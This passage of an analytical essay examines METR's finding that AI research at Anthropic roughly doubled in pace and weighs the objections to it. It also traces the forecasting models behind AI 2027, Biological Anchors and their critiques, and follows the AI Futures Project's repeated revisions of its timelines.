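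If computation grew no faster, doubling the total to 1.1 units would require algorithms to contribute 0.85 units, nearly three times as much as before. The starting figure of 0.3 for algorithms is very uncertain, with estimates from 0.1 to 0.5, and Anthropic's progress may be split differently between computation and algorithms. But this arithmetic helps explain why a doubling was hard to believe in advance.

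METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large role when the speed-up began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. She argues that a hiring spree or a single breakthrough could have started it but cannot explain why it has lasted.

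AI could speed up research without doing any of it alone. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight.

Even if the employees were right, the company's progress could have sped up much less. Suppose, for illustration, that progress rises with the 0.3 power of research labour, because experiments also need computation and good ideas get harder to find. Twelve times the labour then gives 2.1 times the progress (12^0.3), and four times the labour gives only 1.5 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold gain in labour at Anthropic as very unlikely. A forecaster could therefore misjudge how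 much AI helps researchers, or how much progress depends on their labour.

### What people had expected

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. If he meant the effect of AI alone, METR's headline figure is slightly too high for a fair comparison, because a doubled pace with 80% of the increase due to AI means that AI made progress 1.8 times as fast. In that case, he predicted about a fifth to two-fifths of the increase due to AI.

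At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution is a factor of 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's forecast. METR's estimate is also for October, and the average for the whole year would presumably be lower. Greenblatt has not used either point in his defence, and Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong.

METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration either. They reasoned that research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computation, so a marked speed-up would probably need a remarkable increase in something else (uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of the opening of METR's report). In May, however, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the chance that AI would speed up research substantially before it could automate it fully.

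*AI 2027* predicted the right kind of event but dated it slightly too late. Rodriguez says that the speed-up METR found does not appear in the scenario until early 2027. An error of a few months is small for a scenario published in April 2025. The speed-up of AI research had been behind the scenario's schedule in 2025, but in 2026 it moved ahead.

Anthropic also seems to have expected the acceleration. McCandlish said the company had started the process with METR earlier in the year "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He gave no number or date, so nobody can score the accuracy of that expectation.

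In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) inferred from public figures that coding agents had already more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The company had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and applied several standard economic models to the increase, all of which gave a gain above two. Others at METR disagreed. He was estimating researchers' output at the time, and doubling that output need not double the pace of progress. Still, an outsider could find signs of a large effect four months before METR's report.

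If METR is right, several people foresaw that AI would speed up AI research, but Greenblatt's figure was too low and the date in *AI 2027* was too late.

### Other explanations for the steeper line

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the index may show a jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for that gain, Ord gets a speed-up of 1.4 times. As an illustration, if the old pace was 10 points a year, METR's 1.9 times would mean 19 points. Subtracting a one-off gain of 5 points, or half a year's progress at the old pace, would leave 14 points, which is 1.4 times the old pace.

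Results from later models can distinguish a jump from a faster trend, because after a jump the line should return to its old slope. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for a jump. The unreleased models weaken that argument, since they continued the steeper line. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, adds that the index was the main part of the evidence that Anthropic let METR publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. This is a fair reply to Ord, but it relies on evidence that readers cannot see.

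The speed-up may also look large because Anthropic started slowly. When METR includes all developers' models, the figure falls to 1.4 times, and METR offers Anthropic's slow start as one explanation. The other is that Anthropic's earlier models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models were.

The capability scores that Ho and colleagues published support the view that Anthropic was partly catching up, though the check is rough because it uses only two models from each company and a different version of the index. Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, scores 1.67, and Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, scores 2.26, a gain of about 0.49 units a year. Over a similar period, OpenAI's scores rose from 1.77 with GPT-4o to 2.65 with GPT-5, about 0.71 a year. If Anthropic's earlier pace had matched OpenAI's, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.3.

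The benchmarks may also have lowered Anthropic's earlier scores. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. An index with more coding tasks would therefore favour Anthropic, and adding such tasks over time would make Anthropic's progress look faster.

Rising spending could speed up progress without any help from AI. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Some of that money pays for more researchers and computation for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation and examined figures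 on staffing, but readers cannot see how it weighed the staffing figures.

Google DeepMind did not find a significant speed-up in its own research, which also counts against a general acceleration. The two companies may use AI differently, and METR's method might have detected a speed-up at Google that Google's own method did not. But if AI assistance doubled the pace of progress, Google should have noticed at least some of the effect.

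The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is still fairly strong. METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and Rodriguez reports that almost every version showed a pace about twice the old one. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on the result, but ended up convinced. A speed-up of 1.4 times would be consistent with most of the objections and would still exceed Greenblatt's forecast.

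### Twice as fast on which scale?

Anyone who says AI is improving "twice as fast" assumes that every unit on the scale stands for the same amount of capability. Nobody has shown this for any measure of AI. The capability index gets its units from the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues chose. Another curve can put the models in the same order and fit their scores about as well, while stretching some parts of the scale and shrinking others. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the assumed spread of difficulty can matter.

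Progress that is steady on the index speeds up when measured by time horizon, in minutes of human work. Ho and colleagues found that a gain of 0.55 units on the index, about a year's progress at the old pace, goes with a time horizon 7.6 times as long. At that pace, a horizon of 10 minutes would grow to 76 minutes after one year and 578 after two, a gain of 66 minutes in the first year and 502 in the second.

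A single scale can also miss the abilities that matter most for speeding up research. Anthropic's August risk report put one of the unreleased models only 1.5 points ahead on the company's index, which Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well AI could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the same model scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. METR has noted that progress on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, even as AI solves famous problems.

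Some comparisons do not depend on the scale's units. If a company's models reach a given score six months before its rivals' models one year, and a higher score nine months before them the next, its lead in time has grown, however the scores are scaled. But such comparisons cannot show that the whole industry is moving faster, because that requires comparing gains on different parts of the scale.

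The units matter in practice because Anthropic has tied safety measures to them. It planned to have stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development in place by the time AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR used the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

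METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed its threshold. Equally plausible assumptions put the index anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can use it to tell 1.97 from 2.

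## Models that put a date on automated programming

METR tried to measure how much AI was already speeding up research. Other forecasters have built models to estimate when AI will fully automate programming, and then research.

### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report was the forerunner of these models. She tried to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and how much developers could afford each year, then looked for the first year they could afford enough.

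Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra made several guesses from biology and took a weighted average. One guess was that the AI would need about as much computing power as a human brain. GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10²³ operations to train. To project how much computation developers could afford, she combined growth in spending, the falling price of computation, and algorithmic progress (methods that get the same result from less computation). Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

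That now looks much too late to most people in the field, and Cotra had moved to 2040 by 2022. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, tried to find the mistake. He relied on a report card by John Crox, who had compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, but she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, those rates would make algorithms 3.7 times and 243 times as efficient, respectively.

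Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times GPT-3's computation, counting gains from better algorithms as extra computation. Epoch AI estimates that raw computation grows 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, developers would need about 18 years if algorithms improve by 30% a year, and just under 12 years if they improve by 200%.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 result halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered that rate, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad ability. Alexander argues that the narrow test instead understated progress, because most of the easy improvements on it had already been found. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input.

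One of Alexander's readers suggested that if Cotra had used the right figure, she might have adjusted other inputs until the date looked reasonable again. There is no evidence that she would have, but the worry applies to any model whose builder chooses the inputs and can see the result.

### How AI 2027 reached its date

In 2023 Tom Davidson added to Cotra's model a feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. The same loop drives the *AI 2027* scenario. The accompanying *Timelines Forecast* (2025) predicted the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast used two methods.

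One model extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon. The forecasters chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need, estimated how fast horizons were doubling, and calculated when AI would reach that horizon. They allowed for the possibility that the doubling time would shrink.

The other method started from RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning engineering problems. The forecasters estimated when AI would saturate it, then listed abilities the AI might still lack at that point, such as handling very large programs or working without quick feedback on whether it was succeeding. They estimated how long each gap would take to close and added up the times.

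Both methods also assumed that AI would speed up its own development before it could do all the coding. For example, progress that would take 24 months at today's pace would take about 13 months if the pace rose steadily as the work advanced and had tripled by the end.

The forecasters disagreed about the date. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) gives a median of 2028 for Nikola Jurkovic, one of the forecast's authors, and 2032 for FutureSearch, a forecasting company that adapted the models. The AI 2027 model gave December 2028, but Eli Lifland set his own median at 2030 to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

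The *AI 2027* scenario (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has superhuman coders arriving in March 2027, earlier than any of these medians. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median can be later than the most likely year because possible delays can be much longer than the time that faster progress could save.

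Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* pointed out a further problem with scenarios written one step at a time. Suppose a project has five stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking 6 months and a 40% chance of taking 18. A writer who picks the most likely outcome at every stage will describe a project that takes two and a half years. The project has only an 8% chance of finishing that quickly, and on average it would take four and a half years. Lifland replied that he had used "most likely" to refer only to the year the superhuman coder arrives, and that the authors had not simply picked the most likely event at each step.

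### Titotal's critique

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, published a long critique of these models. Its main target was the curve with a shrinking doubling time. In the forecasters' version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, all the doublings together take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting length. The table shows how long an AI would take to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, from three invented starting points.

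| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44 months | 27 months |
| 1 minute | 67 months | 33 months |
| 1 second | 91 months | 36 months |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, an AI that starts out 3,600 times worse reaches the target only nine months later. METR's measurements of current ability therefore hardly affect the forecast date, though they look like its factual basis. The assumed shrinkage matters more. If each doubling took 5% less time instead of 10%, an AI that starts at one hour would need 34 months rather than 27. Titotal argued that the forecasters had too little evidence for this curve to let it determine the date.

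Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author. He accepted that titotal had found a few mistakes and some unclear explanations, promised to fix most of them, and paid a $500 bounty. He had already corrected the model once, on 7 May, which made his dates noticeably later. But he thought the critique did not undermine the main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

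The forecasters also justified the shape of the curve by arguing that if AI will one day beat people at tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some date, which never happens on a plain exponential. A reader of the project's blog objected that an AI needs only a horizon longer than a person's career. Someone who programs for a quarter of a 40-year career does ten years of programming, or about 20,000 hours. The objection seems right, so the horizon doesn't need to become infinite. An early date is still possible, though, because at four months per doubling, a horizon of one hour in March 2025 would pass 20,000 hours around the end of 2029.

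METR's later results so far fit a constant doubling time better than a shrinking one. Starting from 50 minutes in February 2025, a constant doubling time gives a time horizon of 32 hours by November 2026, and a shrinking one gives about 112 hours. METR's figure is 27 hours. The shrinking doubling time would also be under two months by then, while METR found 3.6 months. The new tasks may be harder than the old ones, and growth could still accelerate later, but the data don't show the acceleration that the model assumed.

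### Later, then earlier, then earlier still

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025 and has revised its forecasts several times since. The revisions are easy to misread because the milestone has changed.

| Milestone | When an AI system reaches it |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | It does any coding task the best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply |
| Automated Coder | A leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
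| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Lifland considers the superhuman coder a somewhat more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, so the forecasts in the table below don't form a single series.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
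|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The press reported this as a retreat. In Japan, 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026) gave May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, and described a delay of about four years. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted Kokotajlo's more modest account, which was that the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027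 when they published "and now they are a bit longer still".

Much of the apparent delay came from comparing a most likely year with a median. The new dates were also probably Lifland's, since the model's website initially showed his settings by default. According to Longterm Wiki, the default was later changed to Kokotajlo's settings to reduce confusion.

Three months later the forecast dates moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR had revised its measurements and that new models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about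 six months. It also comes close to double-counting Opus 4.6, whose measured horizon was already in the data behind the faster doubling time.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had lost some faith in the time horizon, since nobody could say what horizon an Automated Coder would need. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. If programmers work u times as fast with AI, the simple version of their model assumes that u − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that u would be 20 for an Automated Coder. Raising u − 1 from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

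The forecast date in this model depends less on the target than on how much AI speeds up programmers today, which is hard to measure. The authors cite a speed-up of 1.04 times, from METR's second trial of programmers, as roughly the lowest plausible value. With that value and Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, the forecast date is April 2030. With the speed-up of 4 times that Anthropic's staff reported in an internal survey, it is September 2027.

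Kokotajlo and his co-authors had two other ways of dating the Automated Coder, from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him almost the same answer. He had chosen the inputs for each one, which makes the agreement less reassuring. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the authors may have subconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Alexander's reader had the same worry about Biological Anchors.

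### The return to 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They took METR's figures to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, a level that *AI 2027* had projected for five months later.

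Lifland and colleagues' own model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest of the three authors'. They therefore tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and extending the speed-ups that its staff reported gave mid-2028.

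They also kept the old model but threw out every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate of the speed-up. The median date in the remaining simulations was February 2027. This is a standard way to update a model, but here it keeps only a small and unusual group of simulations. If the model was wrong because it left something out, there is no particular reason to trust the few that happened to match. The date also moved later when they required the simulations to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 times in May. They listed possible reasons for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

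Most of the methods use data from Anthropic, and little of that data is public, so the methods support each other less than their number suggests. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra, who was alarmed by the findings, also called for far more concrete evidence.

### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* made predictions for 2025, and its authors published their grading of them in February 2026. They estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August they raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. They convert the pace into a date by stretching the scenario's calendar. At 75% of the pace, something that happens 21 months into the scenario would take 28 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

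This percentage is an average of very different measures. The forecasters estimated in February that AI's contribution to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while benchmark scores and the growth of computing raised the average. The August figure isn't directly comparable with February's because the forecasters had dropped the expired predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the SWE-bench prediction, which was too high. Stretching the scenario's timeline also assumes that progress stays behind by a constant proportion, which fails if AI research suddenly accelerates.

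The August grading also covered predictions without numbers. It rated the scenario's "Coding Automation" chapter for early 2026 as very accurate. It rated the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", as mostly a miss, because China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. The graders also judged that leading American companies had not reached the level of security the scenario expected.

An independent tracker had sorted 53 of the scenario's predictions by April 2026.

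| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three groups make up 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. The share would be 87% without the predictions that were emerging or untestable, and 26% if only the confirmed ones counted. One person runs the tracker and approves every change of status, while AI agents collect the evidence. The predictions have no probabilities and count equally, however obvious or surprising they were.

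According to the tracker, most capabilities were arriving later than the scenario predicted, while several security and political developments came earlier. For example, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, about a year before a comparable model appears in the scenario.

Such matches depend heavily on the reader's judgement. FutureSearch compares the scenario's prediction that an AI company would sideline staff sympathetic to AI safety with the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The two are similar, but in the scenario the pressure falls on individuals inside a favoured company, while in reality the government tried to cut off the company itself. FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many of the scenario's details were right, but it found the parallels striking enough to move its median for the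 superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031.

Naam is much more critical of the numbers. The scenario predicted that by late 2026 AI would complete tasks that take people months. He calculates that such tasks are more than 100 times as long as those agents manage in real work at OpenAI and Google. Part of that gap comes from comparing benchmark tasks with messier work, a difference the scenario anticipated. But its later milestones can't be reached until real work is automated.

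### Good updating or a weak model?

At the start of 2026, Lifland expected automated coding in 2032. By November, he expected automated research, a harder milestone, in 2027. Such a large change could mean that he was learning quickly or that his earlier forecasts were unreliable.

Large revisions can be reasonable when the evidence is surprising. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure of a model that gives some event a 4% chance, and puts the other 10% on a rival model that gives it 40%. If the event happens, the forecaster should become 53% sure of the rival. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had also said in advance, in its authors' comments, what would change their minds: evidence that time horizons were growing faster than exponentially, and good studies of how much AI speeds up coding.

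Other forecasters moved in the same directions at about the same times. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of early automation because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. In 2026 Redwood Research reported a higher chance after Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's competing models beat expectations. The swings therefore reflect actual developments in AI, not just the features of one forecasting model.

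But forecasts can also move too much. For a consistent forecaster, the squared changes in a probability should add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. A forecaster might give a milestone a 30% chance and then change it to 10%, 20% and 60%. The squared changes add up to 0.21, which is already the most expected on average by the time the question is settled, and at 60% it is far from settled. A consistent forecaster will sometimes exceed the average, so it would take many such histories to show that a forecaster overreacts.

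Zvi thinks the November revision went in the right direction but should have come months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described rapid progress inside their companies, and he asks why anyone needed METR's visit to believe it. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first found METR's result convincing but became less comfortable with it within weeks. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that a faster pace of AI research is evidence only about automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often think it will need data from outside computing, which an automated researcher can't easily get. METR's report provides no evidence on whether they are right.

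Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic would naturally give its researchers more computation for experiments as they became more productive, and METR did not rule this out. If that computation had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any more help from AI. He had earlier explained the whole speed-up by assuming that AI made each researcher seven times as fast. He now calculates that a company with such tools would rather lose 98% of its researchers than lose the tools. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up 40% of staff to keep their AI tools, which by the same reasoning implies that the tools make them only about 1.3 times as fast.

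These objections seem strong enough that 2027 shouldn't be treated as settled, though they don't show that the new forecast is too early. The revisions have mostly been sensible responses to the evidence, but they discredit the precision of each date. The model that gave what happened a chance of under 4% was the forecasters' most careful, after three rounds of improvements, and other people using similar evidence got very different answers. In February 2026 METR published a version by Thomas Kwa with only eight adjustable inputs, which put the automation of 99% of AI research in about 2032. Alexander, though a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave a much wider range of dates in June in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, with a 25% chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

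Forecasters disagree less about the next few years than the headlines suggest. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, who expects full automation around 2040, gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If it happens, Kokotajlo will have the better Brier score, at most 0.25 against Erdil's 0.64, but a single outcome will be weak evidence of whose model was better.

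It may also be hard to tell whether some of the milestones have been reached. An Automated Coder exists when a company would rather dismiss its engineers than give up AI, and no company is likely to test this. Since August 2026 the forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments deliberately slow it down and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, the forecast won't count as wrong.
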